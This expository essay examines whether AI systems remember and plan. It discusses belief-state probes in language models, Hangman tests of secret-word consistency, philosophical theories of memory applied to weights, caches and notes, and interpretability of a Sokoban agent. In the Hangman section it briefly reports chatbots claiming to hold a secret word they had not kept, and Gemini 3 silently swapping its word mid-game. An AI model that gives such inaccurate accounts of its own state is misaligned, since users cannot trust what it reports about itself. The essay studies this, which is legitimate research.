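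Those networks had trained on nothing else. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave similar sequences to six ordinary open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families, as strings of 20,000 letters such as "F Q V F Q". A model had to work out from the prompt both the kind of process and its current hidden state, much like the maze agent that doesn't know how reliable its light is. Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs had very low values. For two of the four families of process, the activations held more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could account for.

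The researchers then moved the activations at the last ten positions towards the belief that a different history would have produced, and the model's predictions shifted to match. Inserting random beliefs had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use something in these directions. It is less clear that they use the whole belief, since it includes the next-letter prediction, which could have caused the change on its own. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief influences anything beyond the next letter. They also chose processes that the models predicted well.

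The evidence gets weaker as the text gets more natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on documents with a hidden variable that switched between eight states. The best layer gave an *R*² of 0.49, and a readout from that layer identified the current state correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for belief-like structures in Gemma-2-9B without planting any. Of 13 candidates, only a handful passed a test meant to rule out look-alikes, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

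Even a transformer with perfect belief states would not merge its histories the way the tally does. After LLR and RLL, the activations at the last position could encode the same belief, but the key-value cache would still hold a separate entry for each flash, in order. If someone then asked which side flashed first, the model could use those entries to answer.

### Kept but not consulted

A model may make little use of an entry in its cache, since an entry with an attention weight near zero contributes almost nothing. An experiment with altered caches by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues shows how much availability and use can differ. When they simply asked their model whether anyone had tampered with its earlier activations, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 39.9%, although the altered entries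 were in the cache both times.

Written notes have the same weakness, and it is easier to see. *MemHarness* (2026) trained language agents to keep, adapt or reject each memory they retrieved. In a simulated online shop, the agent rejected 72% of retrieved memories even when they came with the matching situation, but in a household game it rejected fewer than 1%. Rejecting a memory can be the right decision, but it means that a stored note doesn't prove the agent acted on it.

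An agent's decision to consult its notes may be detectable in its activations before it acts. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict when an agent was about to recall something. The probes scored 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while predictions based on context length and similar facts scored 0.549. The paper does not claim that the agent uses the information the probes detect.

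Notes also tend to record conclusions without the doubt attached to them. An agent that writes "the reward is on the left" after one left flash has turned a probability of 0.8 into certainty, and when it reads the note later, it may discount subsequent flashes on the right. *Belief Memory* (2026) finds that this makes errors reinforce themselves. It proposes notes that list several possible conclusions with a probability for each, which amounts to writing out an approximate belief state in text.

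### Hangman

Many current language models write out reasoning before each reply, which the user may see only in summary or not at all. The model can consult this reasoning like any other text while it writes the reply. Whether the reasoning is kept after that depends on the software. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on documentation from late 2025, that standard chat interfaces discard it between turns. The reply's cached keys and values could in principle carry traces of the reasoning, but a system that rebuilds the cache from the visible conversation loses those too.

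Hangman makes the loss matter. The host thinks of a secret word, shows a blank for each letter, and says whether each letter the player guesses is in the word. Suppose a language model is the host and has only the visible conversation to go on. Baldelli and colleagues write its reply as

*y*ₜ ~ π(· | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ),

a draw from probabilities that depend only on the conversation so far, *H*, and the latest guess, *x*. Say the conversation fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses N. A host with "planet" must say yes and a host with "puzzle" must say no. But the conversation is the same either way, so the reply probabilities are the same too, and they can't be right for both words. Choosing replies at random doesn't help. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such host can guarantee both a word that stays secret and answers that stay consistent with it.

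This claim is too strong as a general theorem. The proof assumes that the host might have had either word. A host that plays "planet" in every game meets both of the paper's conditions but needs no memory of its choice, because it can arrive at "planet" again each turn. The argument does rule out a host that picks freely among several words and then sticks to its pick using only the visible conversation.

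In the experiment, a simple program played Hangman against the model, guessing letters for four turns. The researchers then copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates. All five fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four and hadn't already given the word away. The researchers ran 50 games per condition on four open models, two from OpenAI (GPT-OSS) and two from Alibaba (Qwen3). The table gives the percentage of Hangman games that each model passed.

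| What the model has from earlier turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Conversation plus a retrieval memory (four systems) | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| Conversation plus all its hidden reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Conversation plus a private note it may rewrite | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Conversation plus a private note updated every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

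The retrieval systems failed because they stored what the players had said, such as the rules and the guessed letters, which never included the secret word. Keeping a private note that contained the word fixed this. The note usually took under 100 tokens, about a tenth of what keeping all the reasoning required. Updating the note in a fixed step after every reply worked better than letting the model decide when to update it.

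Without notes, the models failed in different ways. The smaller GPT-OSS model mostly rejected every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another branch. The larger one often confirmed several words in the same game. Moving the branching point to two, six or eight turns made little difference.

A second task, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness, gave less clear results. One retrieval system reached 50% with the larger GPT-OSS model, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 18% even with a note updated every turn. Without notes, the Qwen3 model often named the illness in its replies.

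### Did the model choose a word?

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial chatbots, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each claimed to have a word and answered a guess as if it did. When pressed, all three admitted that they had no stored word, but the question was leading because it asked them to admit it if they couldn't see the word in the conversation.

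Gemini 3 probably did have a secret word. The summary of its reasoning in the first turn gave the word as GALAXY. When the player guessed A, the next summary gave JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. It seems to have chosen a word, lost it and chosen another without any sign that it had done so. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.1 had a word, because it showed no reasoning before it announced a five-letter word. It hadn't written a word down, but its activations might still have favoured one while it produced the blanks.

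Branching the same conversation many times would help settle this. Suppose we copy it a hundred times just after the blanks appear and ask for the word in each copy, with some randomness in the sampling. (Without randomness, every copy would give the same answer whether or not the model had already chosen a word.) If the copies name 40 different words, nothing that carried over from the first turn fixed the answer. When the blanks appear, the model has a length to match and a probability for each word that fits, and it picks one when asked.

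If 95 copies say "planet", the model might have chosen the word earlier and kept it, or it might tend to produce "planet" whenever it is given this text. The second explanation is plausible, because Baldelli and colleagues found that the larger GPT-OSS model revealed "planet" far more often than any other word. To tell the two apart, we could play ten separate games with identical visible text and branch each a hundred times. A privately kept choice would make the branches within a game agree while the games differed, with "planet" throughout one and "puzzle" throughout another. A host with private notes can produce this pattern, but a host that works from the visible text alone can do so only by luck, because it receives the same input in every game.

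Even if the answers were scattered, the model might have represented "galaxy" while drawing six blanks and then not used that state when answering the later question. Testing this would require examining the activations at the point where the model draws the blanks. If replacing them with activations from a game about a four-letter word makes the model draw four blanks, it had represented something like a word, even if it could not name that word a turn later.

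## Accounts of memory that need no stored content

A Hangman host that has written "planet" in a private note can read the note on every turn and give consistent answers. But the host may not remember choosing the word, since it would behave the same way if someone else had written the note. Philosophers have argued over similar cases since the 1960s, mostly with people in mind. They disagree about whether *episodic memory*, or memory for particular past events, needs a stored state that represents the event.

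### The causal theory

Suppose a man has completely forgotten a dinner he went to, and a friend who was there tells him about it. He can now describe the dinner accurately, but he doesn't remember it. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher explained the difference in "Remembering" (1966). They hold that people remember an event only if they experienced it, can now represent it with reasonable accuracy, and have kept a state from the experience, called a *memory trace*, that helps to produce the present representation. The man's description comes from his friend's trace, not his own. According to *Beyond the causal theory?* (2018), Martin and Deutscher's theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory.

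Martin and Deutscher also require the trace to be a *structural analogue* of the event, so that features of the trace correspond to features of the event. The groove in a vinyl record is a structural analogue of the music, because different music would have left a different groove. A knot tied in a handkerchief as a reminder to buy milk is not a structural analogue, because someone would tie the same knot as a reminder to buy bread. In *Memory*, Deutscher (2017) holds that we remember an event only to the extent that we keep a structural analogue of some aspect of it, and that we imagine or infer the rest.

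Some features of human memory fit this picture badly. Hutto and Peeters (2018), in *The Roots of Remembering*, review evidence that people remember more of a scene than they saw, misjudge how long ago things happened, and can come to remember events that never took place. A causal theorist can accept distortion as long as some structure survives. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, addresses the harder problem that several experiences can shape a single trace. If ten dinners at the same table have all altered the same neural connections, it is hard to tell which dinner those connections preserve. Langland-Hassan responds by revising the theory, while other philosophers have abandoned the trace or the claim that it has content.

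### Remembering as imagining

Kourken Michaelian's *simulation theory*, set out in *Mental Time Travel* (2016), holds that remembering does not require a memory trace. On this theory, to remember is to imagine an episode from one's own past, using a properly working system that gets such episodes right reliably enough. McCarroll (2020), in *Remembering the Personal Past*, identifies the trace as the point on which simulation theorists disagree with causal theorists, who think remembering requires one. The simulation theory draws support from brain studies in which remembering the past and imagining the future produce similar patterns of activity. Oddly, it also implies that people could remember an event in their own lives that they never experienced.

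Michaelian's theory allows for stored content. Hutto and Peeters point out that he gives stored information an important role in explaining how people construct past episodes. He denies only that any of it must come from the remembered event.

The philosopher Markus Werning objects that a simulation can't be reliable without some causal link to the event. Suppose the maze agent can answer questions and correctly reports the light's side after 90% of trials. A left light and the answer "left" then occur together on 45% of trials. If the two were independent, they would occur together on only 25%. Werning relies on Hans Reichenbach's principle that when two separate events are correlated, one helps to cause the other or they share a cause. By that principle, there must be some causal link between the light and the answer.

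That seems right, but the connection could run through a bystander who saw the light and told the agent about it. So the argument doesn't show that the link must pass through the agent's own experience of the light, which is what Martin and Deutscher wanted to show. Werning replies that hearing a vivid report may be an experience that leaves a trace. If it isn't, he thinks the listener is only imagining the event. His reply keeps the link to experience by using the word "experience" much more broadly.

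### Minimal traces

Werning's own view, *trace minimalism*, is that remembering requires a causal link to the past experience but no stored content. An experience leaves behind a sparse fragment of the accompanying neural activity. The brain remembers by combining this fragment with general knowledge to construct a scene, and only the scene represents the event. Under the demanding definition of content used here, a representation must sort things into categories, and the content of a complex representation must depend on the contents of its parts and how they fit together.

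In *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past*, Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues (2025) built an artificial network to test this. The network compresses an image of a handwritten two-digit number into a list of codes. The researchers delete some codes at random and keep the rest as the trace. At recall, a transformer fills in the missing codes from regularities it learned in training, and a decoder turns the completed list back into an image. All the training numbers were divisible by three, so one digit narrows down the other. For example, after a 3, the second digit must be 0, 3, 6 or 9.

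Righetti and colleagues then used a separate classifier to read the digits, and called a digit reliably readable if the classifier got it right at least 80% of the time. When they decoded the trace without the transformer, the second digit stayed reliably readable only until they had deleted 25% of the codes. With the transformer, it stayed readable up to 62%, where accuracy was about 33 points lower without the transformer. They conclude that the network had recalled the number from a trace that did not represent it.

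General knowledge helped less when the number was unusual. Accuracy on whole numbers fell by about 19 points when they broke the divisibility rule. The recalled digits also looked more typical than the originals, a bias psychologists find in people.

The experiment shows that a damaged trace plus general knowledge can be enough for accurate recall, but it is more doubtful that the trace has no content. A score 33 points below the threshold is about 47%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. The transformer has learned what digits look like and which ones go together, but only the trace carries information about which number it was shown. The network uses that information, and a misleading trace would lead to a false memory. By Harding's criteria for representation, the trace seems to have content in a form that is hard to read without help.

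### The radical enactivist argument

*Enactivists* explain minds mainly through what living things do in their surroundings. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed a radical version in books published in 2013 and 2017, on which the most basic kinds of cognition have no content at all. Hutto and Peeters extend it to memory. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A state has content only if it represents things as being a certain way, so that it can be correct or incorrect.
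2. The kind of information that scientists can most easily find in a brain is covariation, in which one thing reliably varies with another.
3. Covariation is not content. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings don't make a claim about its age that could be false.
4. The traces that experience leaves in a brain covary with past events, and nothing else about them supplies content.
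5. So experience leaves no stored content behind.

Hutto and Peeters add that a brain could not store covariation. Covariation is a relation between two things, such as a tree's rings and its age, and they see no sense in which a brain could extract a relation from the world and encode it. Scientists could use a richer notion of information instead, but they would then have to explain how a physical state comes to have information of that kind.

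The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Hutto and Peeters support this step by arguing that no one *yet* has a satisfactory scientific theory of content, a gap that Hutto and Myin call the Hard Problem of Content. This argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in stored content, but it doesn't show that no content is stored.

Hutto and Peeters propose that remembering is an activity that does not depend on stored content. A cyclist who gets back on a bicycle after ten years re-enacts a skill without looking up instructions, and Hutto and Peeters think memory for events has the same roots. Someone who recalls that it has been sunny all week might re-enact moments from several of the days and then judge that it was sunny throughout. The judgement has content, but the person forms it while remembering and need not have stored it.

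One of Hutto and Peeters's examples is Shakespeare's theatre, where a leading actor might have to keep about 71 roles ready to perform. Actors worked from sheets that gave only the barest cues, and relied on the metre of the verse, the layout of the playhouse and each other. Other writers say the actors offloaded information into the theatre. Hutto and Peeters ask what information that was, and think practice in a familiar place is enough to explain how the actors managed.

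But the re-enactments must turn out differently after a rainy week, or the judgement about the sun would be right only by luck. So something that differs between sunny and rainy weeks must have lasted. Hutto and Peeters can accept this, because they allow lasting changes in the brain and the surroundings. *Memory without content?*, a 2021 paper, goes further and argues that radical enactivists and causal theorists are converging on traces without content. Hutto and Peeters still disagree with traditional causal theorists about whether such a trace could ever be more than a covariation.

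### Can training supply content?

The best-known reply, in the spirit of Shea's account, is that a state that covaries with something can gain content through a history of selection or training. Training kept the maze agent's stored bit because it matched the light, so the bit has the function of indicating the light's side and is incorrect when it fails to do so. Tree rings have no such function, because nothing selected them for matching the tree's age.

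Hutto and Myin answer that something can succeed or fail at its function without being true or false. For example, a heart that stops pumping blood is defective but not false. They accept that natural selection can direct a creature's responses at something, such as food, but deny that the creature therefore represents it as food.

They also doubt that selection can settle *what* a state would represent. A frog snaps at small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, these were usually flies, and flies were food, so evolution would have favoured the same frogs whether their internal state stood for small dark moving things, flies or food. The maze bit could likewise stand for the light, the reward or the turn.

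Defenders of the reply can say that content which doesn't distinguish between these options is still content. They can also say that hearts are a poor comparison, because a heart doesn't succeed by matching anything, whereas the bit's match with the light helps explain the agent's success.

Researchers can investigate the origins of an artificial agent's states more directly than those of a frog's. They know what they rewarded, and they can train new copies in mazes where the light and the reward are sometimes on opposite sides. The results would show which covariation the training had picked out, but an enactivist could accept them all and still deny that this covariation amounted to content. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation, including theories based on function.

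### Weights, states and caches

Boyle and Blomkvist, in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, distinguish artificial systems that preserve past episodes from those that reconstruct them. A program called SOAR copies its past states into a store and retrieves one when given part of it, much as Martin and Deutscher's account of memory requires. The robot iCub's memory is more constructive. It had to build the tallest tower it could from blocks, but it had seen each block with only one other shape, so it had to combine several episodes. Boyle and Blomkvist prefer the term *event memory* for such systems, because "episodic memory" suggests human features that these systems may lack, such as an awareness that the event is past.

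The table extends the four theories to weights and caches, which none of them was designed to cover. It assumes that "experience" can mean taking in an input. If experience has to be conscious, the causal and minimal-trace verdicts also depend on whether these systems are conscious. The table also assumes that the agent later answers a question about the event, because the first three accounts require a present representation of the past. An agent that only turns left at the junction doesn't clearly produce one, although a radical enactivist could count the turn itself as a simple kind of remembering.

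| Does the agent remember the event? | Weights | Recurrent state | Key-value cache | Written note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | Rarely: training blends events together | Yes, for whatever structure survives | Yes, if it is the original cache | No: the agent learns of the event afresh |
| Simulation theory | Only if its answers about training are reliable | Yes, if it reliably reconstructs its past | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
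| Minimal traces | No: weights supply general knowledge | Yes, if it rebuilds the event from a sparse trace | Doubtful: the link is there, but the trace is too rich | No: the note is external and has content |
| Radical enactivism | Yes, as a skill | Yes, without stored content | Yes, without stored content | Yes, if using the note is part of a practice of remembering |

Training changes weights by adding a small update for each batch of examples:

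final weights = initial weights + update 1 + update 2 + … + update *n*.

Every training update affects the final weights, but the individual updates can't be recovered from their sum, just as you can't tell from a total of 7 whether someone added 3 and 4 or 5 and 2. This is Langland-Hassan's problem in an extreme form. A language model can sometimes recite a passage from its training text word for word. In that case its weights have preserved the passage's structure, but reciting a passage is different from remembering the occasion of learning it.

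Trace minimalists can easily account for weights, because in Righetti and colleagues' network the transformer's weights hold the general knowledge that completes the trace. For radical enactivists, weights are the clearest case of memory because training changes a network's responses much as practice changes a cyclist's, though they would still resist calling the result stored knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies thought neural networks couldn't.

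Some game-playing agents keep an exact record of past events but use it only to change their weights. The DQN agent that learned Atari games stored its past moves and their results in a *replay buffer* and trained on random samples from it. It did not consult the buffer when choosing a move, so past events affected its later play only through its weights, where their effects were mixed together. Boyle (2024), in *Experience replay algorithms and the function of episodic memory*, argues that such algorithms can still serve as idealised models of episodic memory.

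When an agent has a recurrent state, whether it remembers an event depends on what the state has kept. The agent that tallies left flashes minus right flashes doesn't record which side flashed first. If its tally is +1 after three flashes and someone asks which side came first, "left" is the better answer, because two of the three possible histories begin with a left flash. On the causal theory, the agent has inferred this answer rather than remembered it. A simulation theorist would ask whether the agent is reconstructing its past and whether being right two times out of three is reliable enough. For a trace minimalist, the tally has the right kind of causal link, but whether the agent remembers still depends on how reliable remembering has to be.

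The key-value cache preserves order, so if a user asks a chatbot for the first word of its previous reply while the cache is still in place, the answer meets the conditions of the causal theory. If the software deletes the cache overnight and rebuilds it from the transcript, the chatbot gives the same answer, but the causal chain from the earlier reply to the answer now runs through an external text file. A strict causal theorist would have to say the chatbot remembered the word yesterday and is relearning it today. People who find that absurd have a reason to prefer the simulation theory for such systems, because it doesn't require any particular causal route.

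The route does matter for anything that never appeared in the text. If someone alters the model's activations, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, only the original cache could support a memory of the change.

### The written note

Almost everyone agrees that a sentence such as "the secret word is planet" means something and can be false, but it is harder to say whether an agent that relies on the sentence is remembering. Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised this question in 1998 with the story of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, Otto looks up its street, while a woman named Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's brain does for her, so it is part of his memory.

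Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa disagree because the words in the notebook have only *derived* content. Like traffic lights, the words mean something because people use them to mean it. Adams and Aizawa hold that the content of a genuine memory does not depend on anyone's interpretation. By this standard, a language model's cache can hold genuine memories only if the network's own activations have content of that kind. Otherwise the cache, like the model's notes, does not count as memory.

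Hutto and Peeters reject the assumption, shared by both sides, that content has a location. They say Otto's notebook "only contains pen marks" and Inga's brain contains no stored address either. In their view, Otto still remembers, because the marks prompt him to judge, correctly, that the museum is on 53rd Street. They count this judgement as a memory with content, though he didn't retrieve that content from anywhere. They think a sentence can be true or false only within social practices of making and correcting claims, which Otto has mastered.

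So to decide whether the Hangman host remembers its word, an enactivist has to ask whether a language model takes part in such practices. *The is and oughts of remembering* connects remembering to norms, noting that we can reproach people for failing to remember. A user can reproach a chatbot for forgetting, and it will usually apologise, but it is much less clear that the chatbot is answerable for its claims in the way Otto is. Hutto and Peeters offer no test that would decide this for a machine.

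On the causal theory, the host's position is worse than Otto's. Otto's notebook might prompt him to recall the museum's staircase, which he never wrote down, and that would be a genuine memory. A language model that reads its note in a new conversation has no other trace of the event, unless a developer has trained it on the earlier conversation. If it adds details that aren't in the note, such as that it nearly chose "puzzle" instead, it has inferred them or made them up.

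## Plans inside game-playing agents

Most game-playing programs that plan have a planner built in. Their designers give them a *world model*, which predicts what each action would do, and a search procedure, which uses the model to test sequences of actions before the program moves. A *model-free* agent is built without either and learns from reward which actions work well in which situations.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) found that a model-free agent could behave as if it planned. They defined planning by its effects: an agent that plans should cope with new arrangements of a puzzle, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has longer to think. They tested agents on Sokoban, among other tasks, using levels with four boxes and four targets, where the player can push boxes but not pull them. After a billion steps of training,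 their recurrent network solved 99% of unfamiliar levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in simulator of the future.

The network also solved more levels when the researchers held the player still at the start and let the network keep updating its state. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that showing it the first observation ten times raised its solve rate by 4.7%. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that an agent of this type "paces" in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra updates, and that training rewards this habit.

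None of this proves that the network plans, because a network that only recognised patterns might also need several updates to carry information across the board. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out what it uses the extra time for.

### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained their own agent using Guez's design, and it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. Older definitions of planning require the agent to consult an explicit world model, which would rule out a model-free agent before anyone had examined it. Bush and colleagues' three conditions (forming plans, evaluating them and being influenced by them) require only that the agent predict the consequences of possible actions in any way.

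The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square, so they probed for two properties of each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either value is "never" if the event won't happen. For example, if the player will push a box two squares down and then one to the right, the box's present square and the one below it have the push value "down", the next has "right", and squares that no box will leave have "never". Together, these push values form a map of arrows from boxes to targets.

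Most squares are "never" most of the time, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each direction by its F1, which combines precision *P* (how many of the probe's "up" answers are correct) with recall *R* (how many of the real "up" squares it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For "up" in the second layer, precision was 0.905 and recall was 0.920, giving an F1 of 0.913. The table shows the range over the four directions for box pushes in that layer, with the raw-board probes for comparison.

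| What the probe reads | One square | 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.94 |
| The raw board | 0–0.31 | 0.40–0.42 |

The one-square comparison is too easy, since a single square of the raw board shows only what is on it now. The patch comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. Adding neighbouring squares hardly improves the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores each square's arrow at that square. The raw-board probes' failure shows that a linear formula with a local view can't recover the arrows from the board, but a more powerful predictor might.

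Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its coming moves ("left, left, up, right"). They trained probes on all 2,048 numbers in a layer to predict the move one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only modestly better than probes on the raw board, despite having 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes. So the agent seems to represent where on the board moves will happen, but not when. This doesn't quite fit their definition of a plan as a sequence of actions, because the directions represented for two boxes don't determine which box moves first.

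### How the routes form

The network updates three times per move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a *tick*. They read the arrows after every tick and saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. A simplified example shows why working from both ends helps. Six squares lie in a row, with a box on the first and a target just beyond the last. A 1 means "push right from here", and each update copies a 1 to the neighbouring square.

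| | Sq. 1 | Sq. 2 | Sq. 3 | Sq. 4 | Sq. 5 | Sq. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Working forward from the box alone would take five updates.

If the network searches like this, more time should give better maps. Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the decoded arrows matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. (The score measures agreement with what the agent went on to do, which needn't be the best thing to do.)

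A harder test used levels with a corridor. A box and its target lie at the far end, and a second target lies in the entrance with a box right beside it. The player starts next to that box. Pushing it onto the near target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, making the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. This timing fits other explanations too, since a vague warning signal that spread along the corridor would also take longer in a longer one. The decoded maps give more specific evidence. In the longest corridors, the agent first planned to push the box onto the near target. Its planned path for the player then grew backwards from the far end, and once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the box out of the way.

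This is also some of the best evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. In other examples, it first planned a short route through a passage where the box would have got stuck or blocked the player, then replaced it with a longer one a few ticks later. In one level, it planned to send two boxes to the same target. One box could not go to any other target, and within two ticks the agent had redirected the other box.

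Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing them. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another way round in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent took it in three examples and kept to its old route in two. They suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops searching. They chose these examples from hand-made levels and describe this evidence as qualitative.

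### Levels with no player

The most unusual levels had boxes, targets and walls but no player. The agent still planned routes from boxes to targets, even though its actions could not change anything in these levels and it had seen nothing like them in training.

There was no next move to prepare, so the arrows can't simply be a by-product of preparing one. The process that produces them seems to start wherever there is a box or a target, which helps explain why the agent can also form plans for levels with five or six boxes.

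But it also makes the arrows look less like intentions. A person who works out a route on a map of a city they will never visit represents a possible course of action without intending to take it. The box routes in these levels are similar, and they don't specify who would push the boxes. In some levels, the agent represented a route but stopped representing it many steps later, and Bush and colleagues could not explain why.

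### Steering the agent onto the longer route

An agent's internal map is a plan only if it influences what the agent does. Bush and colleagues tested for this influence in two sets of 200 levels, each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In one set, the player could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the other, three boxes stood next to their targets and the player could push the fourth along a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short option.

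The researchers intervened by adding the probes' vectors to the agent's cell state. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the player had made that move. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors.

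| Layer | Player's path, probe vectors | Player's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors clearly did better on average, but the random vectors did surprisingly well on the player's path. They averaged 27.8% in the third layer, with a standard deviation of 37.9. For five success rates to vary that much around so low an average, at least one must have been around 70% or higher. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can put the agent off it. Consistent with this, when the researchers left out the "never" vectors and only added directions, success fell much more for the player's path than for the box's route. The most convincing result is therefore the 80.6%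 for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked, even though 98.8% is higher.

Sending an agent the long way round also makes it play worse, and making an agent play worse is easier than making it play better. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether they could improve its play. They returned to the corridor with 200 new levels, none of which the agent solved without extra thinking time. This time they added an arrow at the entrance for the player to step *into* the corridor, as if the search had already reached that point. The agent then solved levels it otherwise failed, by first pushing the box aside.

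The added arrow concerned only where the player would step, and the right way to move the box differed from level to level, so a simple trigger that always set off the same behaviour would not produce this result. In the second layer, adding the player arrow was highly successful, while adding an arrow for the box worked no better than adding random vectors. This fits Bush and colleagues' suggestion that the network checks its box routes against the player's path at around this layer.

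### The machinery in the weights

Interventions show that the arrows matter, but not how the network computes them. Taufeeque and colleagues partly worked that out for another network of the same design, trained for two billion steps. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. One of these numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a *channel*, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 that hold the paths of boxes or the player. Many represent a single direction and can be read without a probe, because a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right.

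The channels also provide some of the missing information about when moves will happen. Short-term channels predict roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels predict moves from about ten to 50 steps ahead. If one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down, a long-term channel stores the "down" move until the first box has passed, and then the short-term channel takes it over.

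Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

A few patterns in the network's weights produce most of the planning. One pattern places positive values next to boxes and targets. Another copies a value to the next square in that value's direction, with separate versions for working forwards and backwards. Weaker connections let a route turn a corner, so routes tend to go straight where they can. Where several directions compete at one square, the strongest suppresses the others. Because the copying patterns encode where each push would take a box, the network has learned part of a world model that nobody built into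 it.

Walls put negative values into the path channels. When a route runs into a wall, the same copying pattern spreads the negative value back along the route. This erases the route, and another can then replace it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at a dead end positive. In one level, the network then drew its route through the wall. Across 512 levels, they looked for moments when part of a route suddenly faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. The route survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

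This may also explain why Bush's agent adapted better to new walls than to removed ones. A new wall sends out negative values that erase the old route, but removing a wall leaves the old route in place, and it may keep suppressing the better one.

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the earlier probes for finding a representation that is "predictive, not causal", because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They measured how often an edit could make the agent take a different next action. For the player's movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, and editing along the probe's direction worked only 20.7% of the time. For boxes, the scores were 86.3% and 82.5%, so close that the criticism barely applies to Bush's best result.

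### Planning or learned heuristics?

The main rival explanation is that the agent has learned many *heuristics*, rules of thumb that link patterns on the board to good moves. This is plausible because the agent had 900,000 training levels to learn from. High scores can't rule it out, since an ordinary image-processing network with no memory solved 92% of the same kind of levels in Guez's comparison.

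A set of rules mapping boards to moves leaves much of what happens inside the network unexplained, including why the agent draws routes on a board without a player and why an arrow at the corridor entrance makes it move a box. The explanation that the network grows routes also led to a successful repair. On boards larger than those it trained on, the network fails because its routes fade as they get longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the responsible weights by 20%, it solved a zig-zag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, up from 15 × 15 for the original network.

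Yet each step of the search follows a rule of thumb, such as putting an arrow on a square if the next square has one and there is no wall. The evidence for planning is that these rules combine to build a route, discard it when it fails and try another. A network can therefore follow rules of thumb at each step and still plan the whole route.

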